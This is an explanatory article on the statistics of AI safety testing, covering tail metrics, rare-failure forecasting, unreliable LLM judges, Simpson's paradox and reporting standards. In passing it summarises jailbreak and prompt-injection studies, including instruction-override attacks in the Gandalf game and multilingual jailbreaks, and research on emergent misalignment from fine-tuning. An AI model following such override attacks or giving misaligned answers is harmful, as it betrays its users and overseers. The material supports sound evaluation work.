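Three other summaries describe the tail. A quantile is the value that a given share of scores don't exceed, so 95% of scores are at or below the 95th percentile. A threshold share is the proportion of answers at or above a chosen grade. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score of the worst few percent of answers.

| Summary | Mild model | Severe model |
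|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 95th percentile | 2 | 1 |
| 99th percentile | 2 | 10 |
| Share scoring 2 or more | 10% | 1.1% |
| Share scoring 5 or more | 0 | 1.1% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 2.0 | 10.0 |

Someone who looked only at the 95th percentile, or at the share scoring 2 or more, would choose the severe model. The 95th percentile doesn't depend on how high the scores above it are, and a threshold share doesn't depend on how far scores exceed the threshold. CVaR reflects both the frequency and the size of the worst scores. The worst 5% of the severe model's answers average 3.0, because 1.1% of all its answers score 10 and the other 3.9% score 1. But a model that scores 3 on 5% of its answers could also have a CVaR of 3.0, so testers should report a threshold share alongside it.

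CVaR is often computed as the average of all scores at or above the 95th percentile, but this can give misleading results with whole-number grades. For the severe model, the 95th percentile is 1 and every answer scores at least 1, so the formula averages all the answers and returns the ordinary mean of 1.1. Sorting the answers and averaging the worst 5% avoids this.

None of these summaries can show a failure that didn't occur during the test. The worst 5% of 100 answers is only five answers. For the severe model, the measured CVaR would be 1.0 with no severe answers, 2.8 with one and 4.6 with two.

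### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share p of its answers, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Testers who see no failures in 300 answers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When testers see no failures in n answers, the upper limit is about 3/n (the rule of three). If they find one failure in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one severe answer from the severe model, testers need about 270 answers.

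The rule assumes independent answers. Errors cluster by prompt, so 30 answers to each of ten prompts don't count as 300. The rule also holds only for the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of prompt, and one in a thousand of the prompts that testers draw from is of that kind. About 74% of 300-prompt tests will contain no prompts of that kind. The 1% limit is correct for that mix, since the true failure rate is 0.1%. But if 5% of users' prompts are of that kind, the model will fail on 5% of their prompts.

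Three answers without a failure are very weak evidence that a model handles a prompt reliably. A prompt that fails 63% of the time still passes three times in a row about once in twenty. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (April 2026), Broadwater found that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three answers. The failures were concentrated in a small group of prompts, several of which failed all three times. The worst of the four models failed on 31.9% of answers, but about two thirds of its prompts had no failures.

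In the February paper, the source of the earlier incident forecasts, Broadwater reports that Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 when they answered each prompt three times, but failed on 19.5% and 7.8% of answers when they answered each prompt 100 times. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. The three-run scores give half credit to an answer that neither gives harmful help nor clearly refuses, while the 100-run failure rates count it as a full failure. With the same half credit, the 100-run scores are 0.88 and 0.92.

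Those are still lower than the three-run scores, although both tests estimate the same average on the same prompts. Extra runs make a mean failure rate more precise but don't systematically raise it. For Gemma the remaining gap is about six standard errors, so chance variation in the sampled answers is unlikely to explain it, and some other difference between the tests probably contributed.

The April paper also claims that models change rank under repeated sampling, but it gives no table of ranks. It uses the same framework and four models as the February paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

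### Ranking models by their worst 5%

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, made CVaR their main statistic. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models, and three judge models scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. They combined the four scores h into

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

and converted H to a log-risk, L = −log(1 − H), which spreads out scores close to 1. An H of 0.5 becomes 0.7, and an H of 0.99 becomes 4.6. For each model they then calculated the mean of L and its average over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them. The table shows six of the models. The last column follows from the other two, since the worst 5% of prompts contribute 0.05 × CVaR to the mean.

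| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR, worst 5% | Share of total log-risk from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places when all 11 models are ranked by CVaR instead of the mean. Their CVaRs are close, and Abhishek and colleagues say the models they can't separate statistically are mostly neighbours in the ranking, so this swap may be noise.

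According to the paper's abstract, models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but no such pair appears among its 11 models. The paper's example of models that look similar on average is Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat, but their means differ by a factor of eight and their CVaRs by a factor of 3.4. The rankings may agree partly because the logarithm already gives extra weight to the worst answers, so the mean of L is itself partly a tail measure.

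The tail is more useful here for deciding what to fix. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total log-risk comes from 5% of the prompts, so its developers could find the causes of much of that risk by studying about 45 answers. Llama 3.1 405B's risk is spread much more widely across prompts. The largest contributor to the tail was factual unreliability for GPT-4o and bias, at 43.5%, for Llama 3.3 70B.

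These results depend heavily on the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both judges and test subjects, though the judges didn't know which model had written an answer. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the test would usually miss a failure that occurs in one of every fifty answers to a prompt.

### Emergent misalignment as a threshold share

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give misaligned answers to open-ended questions about unrelated subjects, such as power or social views. They had a judge score each answer for alignment and reported the share of answers below a cut-off.

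Suppose the cut-off is 30 out of 100. A model that scores 90 on 95% of its answers and 10 on the rest has a mean of 86, with 5% of its answers below the cut-off. A model that scores 86 on every answer has the same mean but no answers below the cut-off.

The choice of cut-off can change the result, because a model whose scores cluster around 35 would be counted as giving no misaligned answers. Fine-tuning can also damage a model so that it writes nonsense, which a judge may score as misaligned. Testers can have the judge score coherence too and count only coherent answers. Readers then need to know how many answers were left out, since a model's share of misaligned answers could fall because it wrote more nonsense.

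The share is also an average over questions, so it can hide large differences between them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across evaluation questions. They could predict fine-grained alignment scores after fine-tuning from the original model's activations on the question alone. This suggests that much of the unevenness is real, because sampling noise is unpredictable.

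The choice of questions therefore largely determines the reported figure, and testers who pick the questions that gave the most alarming answers will report a higher figure. Standard safety tests can miss the problem altogether, because such a model can still refuse direct harmful requests, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its literature review.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

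Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size but will still occur among millions of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict such failures from the test queries that came closest to failing. The method has four steps.

1. Measure the probability p that each test query produces the bad output, even if that probability is tiny.
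2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release.

If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches, the straight line means that

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−c),

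where C and c come from the fit. Suppose that one test query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If the pattern holds, it shrinks to 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and to 1.8 for one in 100,000. Among 100,000 queries, the worst one should then fail about 1.7% of the time. If the second measurement had been 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast would be only about 0.3%.

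Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, which takes much less compute than sampling answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across test sizes from 100 to 1,000 queries, they report 72%.

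The average error in the wider set of tests was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were less than 0.02 in absolute terms. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal model fitted to all the queries.

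In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

The log-normal model did well in Biroli's forecasts of ASR@N but badly here. Both results can hold because ASR@N at large N depends on the prompts with the lowest failure rates, while the worst query depends on those with the highest.

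The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries that testers sent, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. It also assumes that the tail follows a Gumbel distribution, one of three that extreme value theory allows. Jones and colleagues checked the worst-query forecasts only up to 90,000 queries, so a forecast for a billion queries relies on the line continuing far beyond that range.

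### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Jones and colleagues used fixed sentences because measuring a tiny failure probability by sampling takes so many answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number with importance sampling. They use a steering vector to build an unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers. They sample k answers from it, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write the same text:

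estimated rate = (1/k) Σ_i [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] · h(x_i).

Here p and q are the probabilities of answer x_i under the original model and the unsafe model, and h is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful, and the original model is on average 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.5/5,000, or 0.01%. With 500 samples from the unsafe model, about 250 harmful answers contribute to this estimate, while 500 samples from the original model would probably include none.

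The estimate is right on average only if the unsafe model can produce every harmful answer that the original could. If it rarely produces some of them, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high. To reduce this problem, Angell and colleagues blend the original model's word probabilities into the unsafe model's and let the original model finish each answer after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the queries.

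On 313 harmful requests to five open models, estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with the rates found by sampling 10,000 answers directly. Overall, the method reportedly needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The comparison left out requests on which direct sampling found no harmful answer, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates. For one request to Phi-4, the reported probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check by direct sampling.

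Small changes in a request's wording can affect the estimated rate more than estimation error does. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful paraphrase. A low rate for one wording therefore doesn't show that the model handles the request safely.

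The estimates for 30% of the paraphrased queries also accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70%. This is a fairly easy test, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both groups and the second group is only a little over twice as large as the first.

Like other uses of steering, the method needs access to the model's internals. It also depends on the judge, and a false flag can distort the estimate more than in ordinary sampling. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer that both models are equally likely to write, that answer has a weight of 1. Among 1,000 samples, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, which is ten times the true rate in the example above.

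### When most of the flags are wrong

False flags set a lower limit on what any of these methods can measure. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 1% of harmless ones. If the true rate is 0.1%, the judge will report

0.1% + 1% × 99.9% = 1.1%,

and about nine flags in ten will be wrong.

| True rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 8% |
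| 1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 99% |

Cutting the true failure rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, would barely change the reported rate. Testers would need about 100,000 answers from each version to detect the difference.

Repeated sampling raises the chance of a false flag, just as it raises attack success rates. Angell and colleagues found that the share of requests with a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.6% with one answer, generated by always taking the most likely next word, to 74.0% with 10,000 sampled answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The corresponding share for Olmo 3 7B was only 17.9%, so the judge must make fewer such errors on that model's answers, but its error rate on Llama's answers could be higher.

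In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) attacked four open models in five ways and had people rate 6,642 answers that the same judge had flagged as harmful. People rated 5,205 of them, or 78%, as harmless. (The paper swaps the harmful and harmless percentages, but its description of the ratings matches the counts.) Four other judges, tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, were only slightly more accurate than guessing.

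The sample behind that second result contained only answers that one judge had already flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The result therefore doesn't show that judges guess on all answers, and the study can't give an overall rate of false flags or missed harm. The 78% is still a serious problem for anyone who counts flags as successful attacks, and it probably varies a lot between attacks. In one comparison, the best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were correct.

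They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 78% of flags are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one flag is right is 22% with one flagged answer, 70% with five and 91% with ten. Errors on the same request probably have a common cause, so the real chances are lower. Adding judges doesn't solve this, because Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which almost all the judges agreed on a wrong verdict.

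Judges also miss harmful answers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of answers could increase the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A new model version could therefore look safer only because its writing style changed.

When failures are rare, people can read every answer the judge flags. In a test with 10,000 answers and a true failure rate of 0.1%, the judge in the example flags about 110 answers, ten of which are real failures. Finding the failures the judge missed is much harder. If testers read 300 random unflagged answers and find no harmful ones, the rule of three shows only that fewer than about 1% of unflagged answers are harmful, and that limit is ten times the rate they are trying to measure. Testers will find more missed failures by reading the unflagged answers closest to the judge's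 cut-off and any that a second judge flagged.

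## Checking subgroups and Simpson's paradox

Failures often cluster in one language, one subject or one type of user. Testers look for such clusters by splitting the items into subgroups and scoring each subgroup. Differences between subgroups, rather than between single items, are called subgroup heterogeneity. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained five versions of a model, each on maths problems of a single difficulty level, and tested every version on all five levels. The versions had nearly identical averages and differed only in their scores on the separate levels.

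Comparisons between two models can also mislead because the models may have been tested on different mixes of items. Simpson's paradox occurs when a comparison points one way in the pooled data and the other way in every subgroup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives a medical example in which treated patients can recover more often than untreated patients overall, but less often among men and less often among women.

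### A comparison that reverses

Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful prompts to each of two models, A and B (not the pair from earlier sections). Some prompts are easy to refuse and others are hard. The table shows how many attacks succeed.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 100 (5%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) |
| Model B | 72 of 900 (8%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 107 of 1,000 (10.7%) |

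Attacks succeed more often against B than against A on both kinds of prompt. B looks much safer overall only because nine in ten of its prompts were easy, while nine in ten of A's were hard. With B's mix of prompts, A's overall attack success rate would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%.

The pooled gap of 16.8 points in B's favor has a standard error of 1.7, so it is statistically significant at any conventional threshold. Within the groups, however, B scores lower, by 3 points (standard error 2.4) in one and 5 points (standard error 5.0) in the other. These data rule out B's apparent advantage but are only weak evidence that B is worse.

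*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) describes the best-known real case of Simpson's paradox. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Women had the higher admission rate in all but two of the departments the paper shows, so the reversal doesn't hold in every subgroup. Weinberger's *Simpson’s Paradox and Tests of Racial Discrimination* uses a wider definition, which covers any association that reverses, appears or disappears when the population is split.

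### How the mixes come to differ

Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, rarely gives every model the same attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 324 crowdworkers to 12 models. The workers chose their own topics and could adapt to the model's replies, so a model that refused obvious requests probably received subtler ones. About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 workers. The number of attacks per model ranged from 1,151 to 17,739, because the researchers needed extra data from one model for training. That model's attacks would make up 46% of the total in an average over all 38,961.

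In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected about 280,000 prompts from an online game in which players try to get a password out of a model. The final level combined three defences that players had already met separately. In six of the nine combinations of model and setting, it stopped a smaller share of attackers than the earlier level with a long defensive instruction, even though it should have been at least as hard to beat. With GPT-4 as a summariser, the final level stopped 75% of attackers, compared with 99% on the earlier one. Only players who had beaten all three defences could reach the final level, so it faced the strongest attackers. Few players got that far, so its rates are also noisy.

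Pfister and colleagues also report that only 2.9% to 6.4% of players beat the final level. These figures match the number who beat it divided by the number who beat all three earlier defences, so they probably count players who quit before trying that level as failures.

Even random assignment can produce different mixes if the probabilities change during the experiment. Partway through the trial, Pfister and colleagues raised GPT-4's share of new players from 10% to 37.5% and cut the share who got the easiest setting, an open-ended chatbot, from a third to 18%. As a result, a larger fraction of GPT-4's players than of other models' players joined when the easiest setting was rarer. Pooling the whole trial would therefore make GPT-4 look somewhat safer than it was.

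Live traffic causes the same problem when two models serve different customers or run in different months. Filters that remove refused or unreadable answers also cause it if they remove more from one model than from another. Revising a benchmark can change its mix of items too. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) tested 19 benchmarks and removed items from over-represented subject areas. Average scores shifted substantially on benchmarks where models performed unevenly across areas, and stayed fairly stable on the others.

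### Adjusting for the mix

Testers can remove the effect of a different mix by applying the same weights to both models:

adjusted rate = Σ_g w_g × r_g,

where r_g is the model's rate in group g and w_g is the group's share of the chosen mix. With half of the prompts easy and half hard, the adjusted rates in the example are 17.5% for A and 21.5% for B.

Pfister and colleagues used this method to compare types of attack. Raw success rates would mislead, because a type that players use mostly on weakly defended levels will succeed often even if it is no better than the others. For each type, they calculated the success rate for every combination of level and model, then averaged these rates with common weights. After the adjustment, telling the model to disregard its instructions worked much better against the summariser than against the open-ended chatbot. The rates were apparently about 50%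 and 20%, although the paper prints them in the reverse order, which contradicts its claim.

The adjustment assumes a causal diagram in which the level, model and setting affect both the choice of attack and its success. The diagram leaves out the player's skill, so if better players prefer certain attacks, those attacks will still look stronger than they are. Pfister and colleagues also excluded the final level for lack of data.

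### A gain that contained a loss

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, studied bias spillover, where training a model to be fairer about one attribute changes its behaviour on others. They trained three open models on 3,847 questions about gender and tested them on nine attributes, including age, religion and physical appearance.

The questions came from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark. In half of them the context is ambiguous, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. For example, a text mentions a male and a female teacher and the question asks who is good at the job. The other half add information that identifies one person as the answer.

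Across all questions, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, by an average of 14.5 points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Splitting the questions by context gave a different result for physical appearance.

| Model | All questions | Ambiguous | With the information added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.5 | −11.0 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 | −14.3 | +20.3 |
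| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 | −2.4 | +8.8 |

Paraschou and colleagues relate this to Simpson's paradox, but the trend reversed in only one of the two halves of the questions. Accuracy fell on that half and rose by more on the other, and the pooled change is roughly the average of the two, so a change in the mix of questions isn't needed to explain it. The pooled gain is a correct average, but it's the wrong figure for someone who worries about models guessing when they should admit that they don't know.

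A wrong answer to an ambiguous question isn't necessarily stereotyped, because the model can also pick the person the stereotype doesn't fit. So the losses show that the models guessed more often about physical appearance, but they don't establish that the models became more biased.

The accuracy figures also count only answers in the required format. Before training, Mistral gave such an answer to 757 of the 788 ambiguous questions about physical appearance and 714 of the 788 others. After training, it answered almost all of them in that format. Counting the missing answers as wrong would shrink its loss on ambiguous questions from 11.0 points to 7.6 and increase its gain on the others from 25.1 to 29.6. The conclusion would stay the same, but a filter that removed more answers could have changed it.

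### When the pooled figure is right

Whether to trust the pooled or the subgroup comparison depends on why the prompt mixes differ. If testers happened to send Model A harder prompts, the difference in mix is unrelated to the models' safety, so the subgroup rates are the right comparison.

The same counts could come from a different experiment. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 attackers at random to each model, and "hard" now describes conversations in which the attacker kept pressing after the first reply. Model B's first reply leads 900 attackers to give up, while Model A's leads only 100 to give up. Each model's replies now affect its mix of easy and hard conversations, and B's ability to end conversations early is part of what makes it safer. The pooled rates of 10.7% for B and 27.5% for A are therefore the right comparison. Comparing only the persistent attackers would ignore B's main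 advantage. It would also compare different kinds of people, since the 100 who persist against B are probably more determined than the 900 who persist against A.

Testers should adjust for features that were fixed before the model replied, such as the language of the request, and be wary of groups that depend on the model's own behaviour.

Forecasting a model's attack success rate requires knowing the mix of prompts it will receive in use. If an operator replaced A with B, and B received A's 1,000 prompts from the original example, B's expected attack success rate would be 32.3%, about three times its measured rate.

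### Micro and macro averages

A micro average divides all the failures by all the items, while a macro average calculates a rate for each group and then averages the rates:

micro = Σ f_g / Σ n_g, macro = (1/G) × Σ (f_g / n_g),

with f_g failures among n_g items in each of G groups. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, show for ratios of this kind that the two agree if all the denominators are equal or all the ratios are equal. In the example, A's micro average is 27.5% and its macro average 17.5%, while B's are 10.7% and 21.5%.

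Macro averages can't produce Simpson's paradox, because they give each group the same weight for both models. A model that is worse in every group will have the worse macro average. But equal weighting is also a choice, and it may not reflect real use. Splitting one harm category into three would triple its weight relative to each other category, even if the model did not change.

Small groups can also make a macro average noisy. Suppose a model fails on 10% of items in each of ten groups, nine with 1,000 items and one with ten. The standard error is 0.3 percentage points for the micro average and 1.0 for the macro average, almost entirely because of the group with ten items.

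### Differences between languages

Early tests found large safety gaps between languages. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study in which attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time when translated into languages with little training data, compared with less than 15% of the time in languages with plenty of it.

Gaps between languages seem smaller in newer models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested several models on harmful requests in English and four low-resource languages, with every response labelled by hand. Only DeepSeek gave harmful responses more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. An earlier study using the same dataset found a rate of 83.5% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili.

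English had the lowest rate in every model, but the differences between languages weren't statistically significant within any single model. If the languages were equally safe, English would have the lowest rate in only about one model in five, so the pattern suggests a real gap that each separate test was too small to detect.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it doesn't understand the requests. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower attack success rates in several low-resource languages, but the models rarely refused there and often failed to understand the request. They may become less safe in those languages as their language skills improve.

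Judges can also create gaps between subgroups. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, translated responses back into English before judging them because its judge was less reliable in other languages. Translation errors can affect scores for some languages more than others. Testers can check for this by having speakers of each language label a sample of the original responses.

### False alarms among many groups

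Scores for small groups vary more by chance, so splitting the data will always show differences. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), pairs of models with similar overall accuracy had a median gap of 1.2 points overall and 4.7 points by subject. Some of that increase must be noise, since each subject has only some of the questions.

If testers compare two equally safe models in 20 independent groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20). Anthropic's test of harmful requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. Testing each combination this way would give between five and six false alarms on average. A critic could then find a language where the new model looks dangerous, and the developer could find one where it looks much improved.

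Buyl and De Bie explain that a system can treat men and women equally on average, and lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people equally on average, while disadvantaging darker-skinned women. Checking every combination of characteristics would catch this, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Ten characteristics with two values each give 1,024 groups, so a test with 10,000 items would average only about ten per group.

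The simplest protection is to choose the groups, and a minimum size for each, before seeing the results. Testers can still explore other groups, but they should test anything they find on new items before reporting it as established. They should also test the difference between groups directly. If a method improves scores by 5 points in one group and 3 in another, each with a standard error of 2, only the first gain is statistically significant. But the difference between the gains is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is no evidence that the method works better in the first group.

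Testers who run many tests can also correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by that number. This limits the chance of even one false alarm, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Testers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one no greater than 0.05 × rank / number of tests, and report that result and all those before it.

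Paraschou and colleagues ran 99 tests and describe no correction for multiple testing. The benchmark defined the groups, so the researchers didn't pick them to fit the results. The losses on physical appearance for Mistral and Llama are large enough to stay significant after any of these corrections. Two of Llama's other losses on ambiguous questions are less certain.

| Method | Sexual orientation (−5.6 points, p = 0.003) | Disability status (−4.0 points, p = 0.011) |
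|---|---|---|
| No correction | Significant | Significant |
| Bonferroni, Llama's 11 tests on ambiguous questions | Significant | Not significant |
| Bonferroni, all 99 tests | Not significant | Not significant |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, all 99 tests | Significant | Significant |

Both results easily pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure because about 80 of the 99 tests showed very clear effects, most of them improvements, which loosens the threshold for the rest. BBQ also includes several questions based on the same scenario, so the questions aren't independent and the p-values are probably too small.

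### Partial pooling and worst-group scores

Testers don't have to choose between a separate estimate for every group and a single estimate for all of them. Partial pooling moves each group's rate towards the overall mean, and moves noisy rates further:

estimate_g = mean + [τ² / (τ² + SE_g²)] × (rate_g − mean).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. Testers can estimate τ² by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the measured rates. Suppose the overall failure rate is 10%, τ is 3 points, and one language has a measured rate of 20%. With 50 items in that language, the standard error is about 4.2 points and the estimate is 13.3%. With 500 items, the estimate is 18.3%. Ganguli and colleagues used a related method, a linear mixed model, to estimate how effective each of their red-teamers was.

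Partial pooling reduces false alarms, but it can also make a small group that is unsafe look better than it is. It assumes the groups are broadly alike, which may be wrong for a language that developers left out of safety training. Testers can pool such languages with each other instead of with English, and they should publish the raw rate and the number of items beside the adjusted estimate.

When each user brings only one kind of request, an operator needs to know how the model does on its worst group. But picking that group by its measured failure rate tends to overstate the rate. Suppose a model fails on 10% of items in every one of 20 groups, and testers use 50 items per group. Over repeated tests, the highest measured rate will average about 18.5%, although every group's true rate is 10%.

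Splitting the items in half, as when choosing tasks for PGR, removes most of this bias. In the example, the second half would give a rate of 10% on average. But each half has only 25 items per group, so that rate would have a standard error of 6 points, and testers may need to collect more items from the group they picked.

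## What to report and publish for each experiment

Testers often score each prompt separately but discard those scores after averaging them. If they keep the scores in one table, they can calculate nearly every summary discussed so far, and others can check the results without rerunning the test.

### The per-item table

The table has one row for each answer the model gave. Suppose testers want to know whether a steering vector makes a model less likely to help with harmful requests. A few rows might look like this, where a score of 1 means a harmful answer.

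| Item | Group | Condition | Seed | Sample | Judge score | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 017 | Swahili | Vector off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 017 | Swahili | Vector on | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 017 | Swahili | Vector on | 1 | 2 | 1 | |
| 018 | English, direct | Vector off | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

The item number lets testers compare the same prompt with and without the vector. The seed identifies the random set of training prompts used to make the vector, or the training run if the intervention is a training method. People label only a random subset of the answers, so most cells in the last column are empty.

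Testers also need to record the settings that apply to every row, such as the model version, the sampling temperature and the judge's instructions. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, note that LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the MMLU knowledge test because testers used different software. They collected public results in 31 formats. Averaged over the formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature, and 30% gave the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate.

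### From the table to a summary

Testers can produce a minimum summary in seven steps.

1. Average the judge scores for each prompt in each condition, and subtract to get one effect per prompt.
2. Report the mean effect, with an interval calculated from the prompts and not from the individual answers, which are clustered.
3. Plot the effects for all the prompts.
4. Count the prompts that got worse by more than a threshold chosen in advance.
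5. Report a tail figure, such as the average harmful rate over the worst 5% of prompts.
6. Report the rate in each group chosen in advance, with the number of prompts.
7. Give the raw numbers behind any ratio or percentage change.

The threshold should be the smallest change that would matter to users. A prompt can still pass it by chance. With 20 answers in each condition, a prompt whose true harmful rate is 50% in both will seem to get worse by at least 20 percentage points about 13% of the time. Testers can collect a second batch of 20 answers in each condition and count only the prompts that pass the threshold in both batches. An unaffected prompt will pass both times less than 2% of the time.

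Publishing raw numbers lets readers calculate figures that the original researchers didn't think of. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper on using language models to choose studies for literature reviews, describes an earlier test of 18 models on three reviews. The models consistently missed relevant evidence, which was clear only because the earlier researchers had published every model's full counts of right and wrong decisions.

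The judge's errors also belong in the summary. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated experiments with biased judges and found that significance tests on the raw judge scores produced too many false positives, even when the judge agreed closely with people. For scores on a scale such as 1 to 5, the risk was highest when standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent judge's scores have little random error, so its bias is more likely to produce a significant result.

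Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, testers take the judge's average over all answers and adjust it by the average difference between human and judge scores on the labelled answers. The labelled answers have to be chosen at random, and Arawjo's software requires at least 15 of them.

### A mock report

Suppose the testers send each of 400 harmful prompts to the model 40 times with the steering vector and 40 times without it, for 32,000 answers. A typical abstract would summarise the invented results in one line, as "Steering reduced harmful responses by 37.5% (p < 0.001)." The fuller report would fit in a table.

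| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers, by the judge's count | 3,840 of 16,000 (24.0%) without the vector, 2,400 of 16,000 (15.0%) with it |
| Mean change | −9.0 points (95% interval −11.9 to −6.1); standard deviation between prompts 30 points |
| Mean change, corrected for judge error | −8.3 points (−13.2 to −3.4), from 300 random answers per condition labelled by people |
| Distribution of changes | Plot attached; quartiles −22, −5 and 0 points |
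| Prompts worse by at least 20 points in both batches | 38 of 400 (9.5%), of which 29 are in Swahili |
| Harmful rate on the worst 5% of prompts, chosen with one batch and measured on the other | 84% without the vector, 91% with it |
| English, direct requests (200 prompts) | 20% to 6% |
| English, role-play requests (120 prompts) | 30% to 18% |
| Swahili (80 prompts) | 25% to 33% (change +0.3 to +15.7) |
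| Vectors from two other random training sets | −8.2 and −10.1 points |

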